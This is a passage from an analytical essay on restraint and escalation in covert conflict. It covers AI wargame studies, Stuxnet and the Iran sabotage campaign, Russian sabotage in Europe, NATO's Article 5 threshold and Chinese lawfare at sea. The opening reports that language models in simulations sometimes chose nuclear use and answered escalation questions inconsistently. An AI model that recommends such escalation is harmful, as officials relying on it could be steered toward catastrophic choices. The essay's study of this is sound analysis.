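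Part of the gap between the two studies arises because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game but only one when it answers a single question. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9 percent of the time on every turn, independently of earlier turns, it would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. That is still well below Payne's figures, so either the way the crises developed in his games or the design of the games must have made the models more aggressive.

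The benchmark's most practical finding is that models are inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. An official who consulted a model more than once in a crisis could get different recommendations on the same question. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose nuclear options when advising North Korea.

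These studies matter for real crises mainly because officials may ask such models for advice. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues more hopefully that simulations with models can help people think differently about escalation and bargaining. That seems reasonable if people treat the results as ideas to examine, but 21 games between language models are very weak evidence of what Washington or Beijing would do about a rival's AI project.

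### Why restraint may not carry over to an AI lead

Players in the cyber games could take their time because the damage had already happened, and a month of looking for the attacker would not make it much worse unless more attacks followed. A rival's lead in AI, however, may grow while officials deliberate. In Two Moonshots, China planned to reach AGI in 12 months, so a government that took three months to check whether the plan was realistic would have used up a quarter of its time to respond.

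Doubt about who was responsible, which held players back in 2025, would not slow anyone down. Officials may argue over how far ahead the leader is or whether its lead will last, but they usually know which country is leading. They would instead be uncertain about what AGI would do. In RAND's exercise, players facing that uncertainty relied on their own beliefs, some of which favored aggression.

The decision also differs, because most of the cyber experiments test how people would respond to an attack, while a government that fears a rival's AI has to decide whether to launch one. The usual finding that cyberattacks seldom escalate may encourage such an attack, since officials who have heard it would see sabotage as a moderate choice. Trump's 2019 cyberattack on Iran is an example of this thinking, and the attack went well.

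Whether sabotage went well again would depend on how the victim responded. The surveys suggest that a government whose AI project was quietly sabotaged would face little public pressure to go to war if nobody had died and nobody knew who was responsible. But Leal and Musgrave found that people react to the scale of the loss, and the surveys ask about losses such as a damaged power plant, not the loss of a country's position in the world for the next 50 years. Sabotage that had to continue for years would also make the victim more afraid of further attacks, and that fear made players in Robot Insurgency more aggressive.

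Some of RAND's players, however, responded to the race by seeking an understanding with China, and players of Intelligence Rising have also reached agreements. Players may also be more aggressive than officials would be because, as League and Dawson point out, games encourage people to act. This bias cannot fully explain the aggression, since players in cyber games held back despite being subject to it too. But different people designed and played the AI and cyber games, so the contrast between them is suggestive at best.

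A proper test would give similar groups the same crisis and change only what was at stake. In every version, a cyberattack would cause $5 billion of damage and kill nobody, but the target would be an ordinary cloud business in some versions and the country's leading AI project in others. Advisers would tell half the groups that the lead in AI was permanent. If restraint disappeared only in the groups that were told this and whose AI project was attacked, the record of restraint in cyber conflict would be a poor guide to an AI race.

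The test would also need Chinese participants. RAND's players were advising an American president, and an American playing Beijing can only act on an American idea of what Beijing wants. The people who played Beijing in the 2018 games preferred to wait and see, but that is weak evidence about what China's leaders would do if they thought an American company was a year away from superintelligence.

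## Iran's nuclear program, from sabotage to open war

For nearly two decades, Israel and the United States used sabotage to slow Iran's nuclear program, and they have since fought two open wars against Iran. No other modern campaign of this kind has lasted as long, and the countries involved risked losing cities.

The dispute is mainly about uranium enrichment. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to raise its share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent. Reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed for weapons-grade material, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran, which says its program is peaceful, first enriched uranium in April 2006, to about 3.5 percent (Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*).

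### Stuxnet

For years, the CIA had slipped faulty parts into Iran's supply chain, with little effect. In *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, Sanger (2012) reported that President George W. Bush then authorized a cyberattack on the underground enrichment plant at Natanz. American and Israeli programmers built the worm later named Stuxnet and tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. Washington involved Israel partly because Israel was considering an air strike, and it wanted the Israelis to see for themselves that sabotage was working.

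Natanz had no internet connection, so the Stuxnet worm traveled on thumb drives. It recorded the plant's normal signals for weeks, then replayed them to the control room while it changed the centrifuges' speed. One sequence pushed the motors from 1,064 cycles a second toward 1,410, close to the speed at which the rotors fly apart. The worm stopped after 15 minutes and waited about 27 days before the next attack. An earlier version, apparently active by late 2007, closed valves instead of changing the centrifuges' speed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013).

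Stuxnet is usually estimated to have damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) derived that figure from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had up to 8,692 installed. In an ordinary year, up to 10 percent of its machines broke, or about 870, so Natanz seems to have lost more centrifuges within months than it normally lost in a year. Sanger's anonymous officials gave nearly the same number but dated the loss to the summer of 2010, though the inspectors' counts are better evidence for the date.

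It is less clear how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program. The Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years. In 2016, The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?* put the delay at "only a year or so". Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, judged that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and might even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), she reasoned that the worm exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix.

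Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. That growth alone doesn't show that Stuxnet failed, because the stock would grow even if the plant ran slowly. But Albright and colleagues found that the rate of production also rose while the centrifuges were breaking, though it stayed far below what the machines were designed to achieve. Stuxnet therefore seems to have delayed the program by less than two years.

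Iran first denied that Stuxnet had hit its enrichment plants, but President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad later conceded that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". The United States did not admit any role. Iran set up a military cyber unit and, as *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts, used data-wiping malware in 2012, but it did not retaliate with military force.

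The Stuxnet attackers abandoned one limit by using code to destroy a rival's equipment, but they kept others. They dropped no bombs, apparently killed nobody, and left Iran able to blame its own engineers for the damage, some of whom it fired. According to an estimate in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), well over half of the worm's development cost went into hiding the attack.

### Killings, and a deal

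The limit on deaths did not last. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists. Most observers assumed Israel was responsible, but it did not say so. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton condemned the killings. In February 2012, bombs targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied it. Both governments were now willing to kill, but they still did it in secret and on a small scale.

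Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister at the time, later wrote that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu nearly ordered an attack on Iran three times, coming closest in 2012. Barak had warned of a "zone of immunity", the point at which Iran would have so much equipment deep underground that Israeli bombs could no longer stop its nuclear program.

In 2015, Iran accepted a deal with six powers that capped enrichment at 3.67 percent in return for relief from sanctions. It shipped out 98 percent of its nuclear fuel. Many of Obama's aides believed that sabotage had helped persuade Iran, partly by showing its leaders how deeply foreign spies had penetrated the program. The New York Times also called sanctions and diplomacy critical. It cautioned that it might take years to learn how much the sabotage had mattered, since Iran might have given up the program anyway.

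### The explosion of 2020 and the blackout of 2021

President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019, which The Iran Primer describes as retaliation for new American sanctions. Sabotage resumed in July 2020, when an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz. Iran called the explosion sabotage, and a previously unknown group claimed responsibility, but no government did. That November, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's former weapons program. Iran blamed Israel, which did not comment.

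In December, Iran's Guardian Council approved a law requiring major nuclear advances, according to a timeline by FDD (2024), a Washington group that favors pressure on Iran. The killing probably sped up the law's passage, but its stated purpose was to get sanctions lifted. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and suspended snap inspections in February.

On April 11, 2021, during talks on reviving the nuclear deal, a power failure damaged centrifuges at Natanz. AFP's *Iran-Israel tensions since Natanz blast* (2021) reported that Iran first called it an "accident" and, within hours, "terrorism". Unnamed officials told Israeli newspapers that Israel was responsible. Washington denied any role. NIAC's *Natanz Incident Threatens to Undermine Diplomacy with Iran* cited intelligence sources who thought restoring production could take nine months.

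On April 17, six days after the sabotage, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet. A government spokesman presented this as a response to the sabotage and said Iran could quickly reverse it. Initial output was only nine grams an hour, according to Iran Watch, so at this stage the enrichment served more to send a message than to build a stockpile. Iran had hurt its enemies without attacking them, and the talks continued.

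### Syria's silence

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 went differently. Bush had preferred to take the matter to the UN Security Council, but Prime Minister Ehud Olmert answered that Israel could act alone. The Israeli army expected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to respond by firing missiles at large cities (Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018)). CIA analysts thought that even an American strike would lead to all-out war. Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, later admitted to the Israeli news site Ynetnews that they were wrong.

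Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007 but did not acknowledge the strike. Its security services reasoned that Assad, having broken his commitments to the IAEA by hiding the building, would prefer to keep the attack quiet rather than retaliate, as long as nobody humiliated him. Syria first claimed to have driven off intruding aircraft. Assad then told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military site. He reserved the right to retaliate but never did. Israel did not confirm the strike until 2018. According to the documents it released, it had stayed silent for fear of a Syrian response (DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007*).

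It is hard to know how much the silence mattered. Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, broke it within weeks by acknowledging the raid, and American officials described the reactor publicly in 2008. Assad still did not retaliate, so he may have been too weak to fight. Silence probably helped most in the first days, when he was deciding how to respond.

This kind of pretense was harder for Iran to keep up, because Natanz was a declared plant that inspectors visited and Iran wanted to be seen as a victim. Israeli leaks in 2021 made the pretense impossible.

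### From secret attacks to open war

In 2024, Iran and Israel began openly attacking each other's territory, ending the last major restraint to fall before the wars. The cause was the conflict that followed Hamas's attack on Israel, not Iran's uranium enrichment. In April, after an Israeli strike on its consulate in Damascus, Iran openly launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel replied with a small strike near Isfahan that it did not officially claim. In October, after Israel had killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel announced its reply, which badly damaged Iran's air defenses. It did not attack Iran's enrichment plants in either exchange.

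Israel dropped that limit on June 13, 2025, when it bombed Iran and openly claimed the attack. The day before, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing started. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities, and on June 22 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

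Iran's response to the American bombing was restrained. It fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning, and said the number matched the bombs the Americans had dropped. A ceasefire began the next day. Iran was offering a limit of the kind Schelling described, and for a while the other side accepted it.

The ceasefire lasted eight months. On February 28, 2026, during nuclear negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked again, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and called for the overthrow of the government. Israel's defense minister called the attack "pre-emptive". It better fits the definition of a preventive war, because the bomb the attackers feared did not yet exist, and the IAEA had found no evidence that Iran was building one.

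Iran now had little reason to hold back. It fired on American bases and on targets in Gulf states, including commercial data centers, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil. Neither a ceasefire in April nor a memorandum in June ended the war. In late November the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)). On December 4, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that the United States was blockading Iranian ports and that Trump thought new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

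### Did sabotage postpone the war or prepare it?

Sabotage may have postponed war for years by giving Israel and the United States an alternative to bombing, as Peter Schram's model of hassling would suggest. The opposing reading is that it hardened Iran's program and its politics until open attack looked like the only option left. The timeline of Iran's enrichment, drawn largely from The Iran Primer's *Biden & Iran* and the Arms Control Association, offers some support for both readings.

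| Date | Iran's enrichment | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | Low-enriched stock grows about tenfold | Stuxnet, killings and tighter sanctions |
| 2015–2016 | Iran accepts a 3.67% cap and ships out most of its fuel | Sanctions relief in a negotiated deal |
| July 2019 | 4.5% | The US left the deal and restored sanctions |
| January 2021 | 20% | Fakhrizadeh's killing and the December law |
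| April 2021 | 60% | The Natanz blackout |
| June 2025 | About 441 kg enriched to as much as 60% | Four years without a new deal |

The argument that sabotage postponed war is strongest for the years before 2015. Officials wanted Stuxnet to keep Israel from bombing, and Israel did not bomb. But even the highest estimate of the delay to Iran's program is two years, and more than 15 years passed between the damage at Natanz and the war of 2025, so sabotage cannot account for most of that time. Israel also came closest to attacking in 2012, after Stuxnet, and it had other reasons to wait, including Bush's refusal to supply the bombs it needed. At best, sabotage added a year or two for sanctions to take hold and for negotiators to reach a deal, which did far more to shrink Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

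The evidence that sabotage hardened Iran's position is strongest after 2018, when no deal was in force. Iran's two largest increases in enrichment came soon after a killing and a blackout. But sanctions also played a part. Iran had already broken the agreed limits in response to them, and two days before the blackout, American intelligence published a forecast that Iran would consider 60 percent enrichment if it got no sanctions relief. The blackout may have affected when Iran moved to 60 percent more than whether it did. Sabotage also did not drive the program underground, because Natanz was an underground plant before Stuxnet existed.

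Still, the attacks of 2020 and 2021 seem to have done the attackers more harm than good. Iran lost perhaps nine months of production at one plant, but it gained a public justification for making material much closer to weapons-grade. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of this material, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, according to the IAEA estimate in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The stockpile then became one of the main arguments for attacking Iran.

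Neither reading explains why war came in 2025 rather than 2022. The events of 2024 do more to explain the timing. By the end of that year, Iran had lost much of its air defense, its ally Hezbollah was badly weakened, and Israel and Iran had each survived direct fire from the other. Covert work also helped the open attack directly, because Israeli agents had smuggled drones into Iran and used them against its defenses on the first night. In the models, sabotage is a substitute for war, but the same spies and networks can be used for both.

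Bombing has not resolved the nuclear dispute either. The attackers destroyed machines but lost track of the uranium. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the program, but eight months later he said Iran had restarted it.

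### What carries over to AI

Several features of the Iranian case would recur in a contest over AI:

- **Fixed sites.** Data centers, like enrichment halls, are large, expensive and hard to move. What they produce is not. A few hundred kilograms of uranium can leave a building before the bombs arrive, and so can a file of model weights.
- **Secrecy.** An attacker can disguise sabotage as bad engineering, as Stuxnet's designers did. A government with a secret AI project might also behave like Assad and hide an attack to avoid admitting what it had been building. A company with paying customers could not.
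- **A feared point of no return.** Barak worried about the moment when an attack would stop working, which would come well before Iran had a bomb. A rival might fear the same of an AI project that was about to disperse its computing or begin an intelligence recursion, and might strike early for that reason.

The most important difference is that Iran had no nuclear weapons. It could close a strait and hit its neighbors, but it could not threaten to destroy American cities. China and the United States can threaten to destroy each other's cities, so moving from sabotage to bombing would be far more dangerous for either of them. Each could also respond to sabotage of its AI projects by sabotaging the other's, whereas Iran had to find other ways to retaliate.

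Iran's nuclear program was also slower to rebuild than an AI project would be. A wrecked enrichment plant takes years to replace, while an AI developer with backups could resume a ruined training run on other machines within days. Saboteurs might therefore have to attack AI projects more often, which would give both sides more chances to retaliate.

Inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges every few months until the bombing. Their reports let outsiders estimate the damage from Stuxnet, and their cameras showed the attackers some of the results. No agency tracks AI companies' capabilities in this way. A government that sabotaged a rival's training run might never learn whether it had delayed the rival by two weeks or two years, and it would have to decide what to do next without knowing.

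## Russian sabotage in Europe and NATO's threshold for collective defense

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have blamed Russian intelligence for fires, explosions and armed drones in countries that supply Ukraine. Moscow denies it. Most of these countries belong to NATO, a 32-member alliance that has never said how much sabotage would trigger its promise of collective defense. Russia and NATO both have nuclear weapons, whereas Iran had none when Israel and the United States sabotaged its nuclear program.

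### Counting the attacks

Estimates of the campaign's size vary widely because researchers count different things. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, keeps one of the stricter lists. The list includes foiled plots, but only cases in which the evidence lets researchers "confidently" blame Moscow, according to The Moscow Times (2026). In February 2026, ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) added 41 incidents, bringing the total since the invasion to 151. German security agencies recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone.

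*Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports that Dragonfly, a risk-analysis firm owned by Dow Jones that counts any incident "potentially linked" to Russia, had found more than 800 by August 2026. It counted 194 in the first eight months of 2026, up 62 percent from a year earlier. But stray military drones from the war in Ukraine made up over a third of those. Without the drones, the 2026 figure falls below 130, compared with about 120 incidents of every kind in the same months of 2025. Drones that may not have been aimed at NATO could therefore explain most of the increase.

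The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, published newer figures in November. Sabotage rose 16 percent in the year to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks doubled from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosives rose from 4 to 11. But the total number of Russian operations, including reconnaissance and intimidation, fell over the same period, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026). The published percentages imply about 90 operations, down from about 100.

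Trackers can report very different numbers of incidents for overlapping periods. CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* found that Russian attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Seth Jones of CSIS then counted only four cases of actual or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). The IISS, which uses a broader definition, recorded 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025, half of them in Germany.

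Police work affects the figures too. Dragonfly counted 89 arrests for 100 incidents in the Baltic states, 69 for 210 incidents in Germany, France and Britain combined, and none in Finland or Bulgaria. A tracker that counts only proven cases will record more Russian sabotage where the police investigate harder. This may be part of the reason that Poland has 31 of the ICCT's 151 cases, more than any other country (Notes from Poland (2026)), though Poland is also a main supply route to Ukraine.

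The combined number of fires and explosions, which rose from 11 to 25, is better evidence of escalation than the totals, because investigators seldom mistake a bomb for something else. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the attacks were independent, an increase that large would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Attacks actually come in clusters, which makes a chance increase somewhat more likely than that, but the rise is probably real.

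Russia now hires outsiders to carry out most of its sabotage in Europe. Its own officers carried out 64 percent of the incidents that Dragonfly recorded before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024. After European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, Moscow turned to criminals and people it recruited online. Some of them don't know what is in the packages they carry. Hiring amateurs makes an attack easier to deny but gives Moscow less control over the harm. RUSI's *How Low-Skill Russian Sabotage Drives High-Stakes Outcomes* warns that the amateurs' incompetence could cause unintended escalation.

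### What Articles 4 and 5 require

Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty lets any ally call for consultations when it thinks its territory, independence or security is under threat. The allies must then talk, but they don't have to do anything else. They had used Article 4 seven times before September 2025.

Under Article 5, an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them. Each ally must then help with "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force but doesn't have to. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. NATO decides by consensus, so one government could block a collective response, although willing allies could still help the victim under the UN Charter.

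In 2014 the NATO allies declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and in 2016 they said the same of hybrid attacks. They have not set the level of damage that would trigger Article 5 for either kind of attack, or for a series of small attacks taken together, and would decide case by case.

### Parcels, and a private warning

In July 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania with incendiary devices hidden in massage cushions caught fire at freight sites in Germany, Poland and Britain. Nobody was hurt, but one parcel ignited at Leipzig airport while waiting for a connecting flight, and the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service later said it could have brought down a plane.

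Lithuanian prosecutors blamed Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Polish investigators thought the parcels were a trial run for attacks on flights to the United States and Canada. Police in several countries made arrests, and that October Poland closed the Russian consulate in Poznań over sabotage.

The United States responded in private. The New York Times revealed in January 2025 that President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his CIA director, William Burns, had warned senior Russian officials that Washington would hold Russia responsible for enabling terrorism if the sabotage caused mass casualties. American officials did not know whether Vladimir Putin had ordered the plot or even knew of it, so they also wanted to make sure he heard about it.

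The warning set a fairly clear limit, mass deaths, but left the punishment vague. Keeping the warning private gave Putin a chance to stop without appearing to give in, and spared Biden from having to enforce a public threat. Secrecy had similarly helped contain the air war over Korea.

It is hard to tell whether the warning worked. No cargo plane has crashed, and the fall in CSIS's count in early 2025 would fit a Russian decision to hold back. But arrests and the new American administration's peace efforts could also explain it, and IISS recorded a wave of activity over the same winter. In May 2025, German prosecutors announced the arrest of three Ukrainians suspected of testing routes for new parcel bombs. In August 2026, a drone carrying explosives turned up at the same airport, Leipzig/Halle, where a Ukrainian cargo aircraft was a potential target, but the explosives failed to go off.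 If the warning had any effect, it may have protected flights to North America rather than aviation in general.

### A tanker's anchor

On December 25, 2024, the *Eagle S*, a Cook Islands-flagged tanker carrying Russian fuel, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometers along the floor of the Gulf of Finland. It damaged four data cables and a power cable between Finland and Estonia. Repairs cost at least €60 million. Finnish authorities boarded the ship, and prosecutors later charged the captain and two officers, who blamed a technical fault.

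In October 2025, a Helsinki court dismissed the case without deciding whether the crew had acted on purpose. The damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial waters, so the court held that under the law of the sea only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries could prosecute them. The prosecutors appealed.

Nobody has proved that Russia ordered the damage to cables in the Baltic. CSIS lists anchors among the main weapons of the Russian campaign, but American and European officials told The Washington Post in January 2025 that the recent breaks were probably accidents, caused by poorly trained crews on badly maintained ships.

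The case showed that a ship can cut a country's cables, deliberately or not, in waters where that country may lack the legal authority to punish anyone. NATO responded in January 2025 with Baltic Sentry, an operation that uses ships, aircraft and naval drones to watch over the cables. Patrols can make it harder to attack cables unseen, but they don't settle who may prosecute the crew.

### Drones over Poland

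On the night of September 9–10, 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several of them, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Many of the drones were cheap decoys without explosives. Nobody was hurt, and the worst damage was to a house. Polish media later reported that a missile from a Polish fighter had probably caused that damage.

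The allies agreed that the drones that entered Poland were Russian but disagreed about whether Russia had sent them deliberately. Poland said it had, while President Trump suggested that the flight might have been a mistake. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Poland requested Article 4 consultations, and NATO strengthened its eastern air defenses under Operation Eastern Sentry.

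Nine days later, three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and Estonia also invoked Article 4. Allied jets intercepted the Russians but did not fire. The two incidents suggest that NATO will destroy a drone but will tolerate a brief intrusion by a crewed aircraft that does not seem about to attack.

### A bomb on a Polish railway

On November 15, 2025, an explosive charge damaged railway track near the Polish village of Mika, on a line that carries supplies toward Ukraine. The blast caused no casualties, but Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the attackers had probably meant to destroy a train, according to CP24's *Alleged Russia-directed sabotage in Europe risks mass-casualty event, think tank warns* (2026). Polish authorities identified two Ukrainian suspects who they said worked for Russian intelligence and had fled to Belarus.

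Poland sent troops to guard its railways and closed the last Russian consulate in the country, in Gdańsk. It had already closed those in Poznań and Kraków over earlier sabotage. The attack came closer to killing many people than the drones had, yet Poland did not call for Article 4 consultations. A bomb that two hired men plant on a railway looks like a crime rather than a military matter, unlike a missile or drone that crosses a border, even if the same government is behind both.

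### Why NATO leaves the threshold vague

On December 2, 2026, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the alliance is always somewhat ambiguous about Article 5 because it doesn't want the outermost limit to be too clear. He added that Russia still knows where that limit is, the Slovene newspaper Primorske novice reported in *Rutte* (2026).

There is a good case for leaving the threshold undefined. If NATO announced that ten deaths would trigger a military response, Russia might conclude that killing nine was safe, and NATO might have to fight over an accident that killed eleven. The allies would also have to agree on the number in advance, and Moscow would learn more from a public failure to agree than it does from their silence. Without a fixed threshold, the allies can find out what happened before they decide how to respond.

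The argument against ambiguity is that Russia may misjudge the threshold. Henry Wilkinson, Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer, told Cole that the threshold is probably unclear to Russia and also unclear to NATO's own members. Rutte may be right about the extremes, since Russia surely knows that sending tanks into Estonia would mean war and that burning a warehouse would not. But Russia can hardly know what would follow if a bomb derailed a train and killed 200 passengers, because the allies don't know either.

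Ambiguity also becomes less effective with repeated attacks, because each one that brings only a mild response helps Russia work out what it can do without starting a war. Experts and diplomats told Euronews, in *NATO's deterrence 'weakened' by lack of response to Russian attacks* (2026), that Europe's failure to respond properly was making the Kremlin more willing to take risks. American statements may have the same effect. In November 2026, Jared Kushner, an American envoy in the talks on Ukraine, praised Putin's "restraint" in not using nuclear weapons.

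Russia has been more explicit about one of its own limits, threatening to use nuclear weapons if NATO blockades Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, as Cole (2026) notes in *Map shows how Russia has escalated sabotage attacks on NATO this year*. An explicit threat leaves less room for misunderstanding, but if NATO imposed a blockade anyway, Russia would have to choose between backing down and nuclear war.

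NATO could keep Article 5 vague but be more specific about smaller penalties. In September 2026, Rutte urged governments to give Ukraine more support after each incident if they "really want to send a signal to the Russians" (The Brussels Times' *NATO says it is ready to counter Russian hybrid attacks* (2026)). If governments promised this in advance, every bombing traced to Russia would increase the support for Ukraine that Russia wants to reduce. Hanna Pervak of Radio Svoboda reported that Rutte has also said NATO's responses are not always public. Secret retaliation might deter Moscow, but outsiders cannot judge whether it does.

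### A limit that holds, or one that moves

Russia and NATO have avoided open war since 2022, but both now take actions short of it that would have been startling in 2021. Half of the suspected sabotage incidents that Dragonfly recorded from June to September 2026 targeted military or defense-industry sites, up from fewer than one in ten before that. NATO pilots have shot down Russian drones, and Estonia decided in November 2026 to close all its border crossings with Russia after a suspected GRU plot against a drone maker. These responses are stronger than the expulsions of a few years ago, so Europe is not simply tolerating more from Russia.

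PRIF Blog's *Not Yet War, but Peace Long Gone* (2026) describes two common readings of Russia's sabotage campaign. One is that Russia is preparing for a larger war by probing the ports, cables and power grids it would attack first, so the limit on open war looks temporary. The other is that sabotage is itself the conflict because Russia is too weak to fight NATO with conventional forces, so the limit looks fairly durable. PRIF finds both readings inadequate and expects the attacks to intensify however the war in Ukraine ends.

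The absence of mass deaths is weak evidence that Russia is avoiding them. A parcel caught fire on the ground instead of in the air, a railway bomb damaged the track without derailing a train, and an explosive drone failed to detonate. If, for illustration, one in a hundred arson or bomb attacks killed dozens of people, the chance of at least one such disaster in a year would be 10 percent with 11 attacks and 22 percent with 25. The IISS warns that a disaster of this kind could bring calls for retaliation and divide European governments.

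Some in NATO want to act before that happens. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs its military committee, told the Financial Times in late 2025 that the alliance was considering a more aggressive approach to hybrid attacks, and that a preemptive strike could count as defensive. He acknowledged that this was far from NATO's usual way of thinking. *War Without End* (Greene, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Europe must either act or let Russia keep setting the terms of escalation. The allies have not agreed on how far to go. When asked at their December 2026 meeting about shooting down a Russian missile while it was still over Ukraine, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that a country under attack has the right to defend itself, but Rutte said there was no consensus on doing so (Teige, 2026, *Rubio and Rutte's Unsettled Red Line*).

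Russia's sabotage has so far failed to coerce Europe. The IISS found that it had not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, and European defense spending rose by about 12 percent in both 2024 and 2025. This failure is weak evidence about whether sabotage of an AI project would work, because that sabotage would only have to cause a delay. Europe's slow and divided responses are also a poor guide to what Washington or Beijing would do. Either might react faster, since neither would need the agreement of 31 allies before striking back.

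## Chinese pressure at sea and the use of legal claims

Much of China's coercion in the South China Sea is open, whereas Russia denies its sabotage in Europe. China's coast guard blocks Philippine boats and fires water cannon at them, then says it was enforcing Chinese law. These tactics have given China control of some disputed waters without a war. They have also injured a number of Filipinos, and in 2024 the Philippine president came close to saying that a death would mean war.

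### Law in place of force

Charles Dunlap, an American air force lawyer, introduced "lawfare" in its current sense in a 2001 essay, calling it "the use of law as a weapon of war". Dunlap (2009) later broadened this to using or misusing law as a substitute for military means. The definition applies whether or not the country using the law is in the right, so it covers both a small country that sues its invader and a large one that invents a border.

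China's leaders approved a doctrine of "three warfares" for their armed forces in 2003. Public opinion warfare promotes China's version of events at home and abroad, psychological warfare weakens an opponent's will, and legal warfare supplies the grounds for calling China's conduct lawful and the opponent's unlawful. The three support one another. For example, a coast guard spokesman is more persuasive when he can cite a statute, and fishermen may stay at home if they hear they could go to a Chinese jail.

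A government can create a legal claim on its own by passing a statute or publishing coordinates. It can then send ships to act on the claim, but it has to keep them there. Bringing a case is harder because the government needs a court with jurisdiction and may lose. A judgment carries far more authority than a claim, though the winner may have no way to enforce it. China has mostly created claims, while the Philippines has both created claims and brought a case.

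### The ruling of 2016

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China and the Philippines have both joined, gives a coastal state exclusive rights to the fish, oil and gas within 200 nautical miles of its shores. China also claimed historic rights inside a "nine-dash line" around most of the South China Sea. In 2012 it took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island. The next year the Philippines began an arbitration case, in which China refused to take part.

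The tribunal ruled in July 2016 that the convention had extinguished any such historic rights. It also found that Second Thomas Shoal, which is under water at high tide, lies in the Philippine zone and that no state can own it as territory. It did not decide who owns Scarborough Shoal, where a few rocks stay above water at high tide.

China calls the award null and void. It argues that the dispute is about sovereignty over land, which the convention does not govern, and about sea boundaries, which China excluded from compulsory arbitration in 2006. The argument has some force at Scarborough Shoal, where sovereignty is unresolved, but it is weak at Second Thomas Shoal, which has no land over which a state could claim sovereignty.

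The tribunal also had to decide what counted as military, because the convention lets states exclude disputes over military activities from compulsory settlement. It declined to rule on the stand-off around a Philippine warship at Second Thomas Shoal because it considered the stand-off military, but it ruled on China's artificial islands because China had insisted that they were civilian. A state that calls an operation law enforcement can therefore lose the military exemption.

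*Maritime Coercion and Gray Zone Conflicts*, by Coralluzzo and De Ninno, describes a clash in late 2018 in which Russia's coast guard rammed and fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels, injured six sailors and captured the crews. Russia later argued that the operation had been military, but an international tribunal thought it looked more like law enforcement and ordered the sailors' release.

### Four Chinese measures

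Since 2021 China has given its coast guard more domestic rules to enforce.

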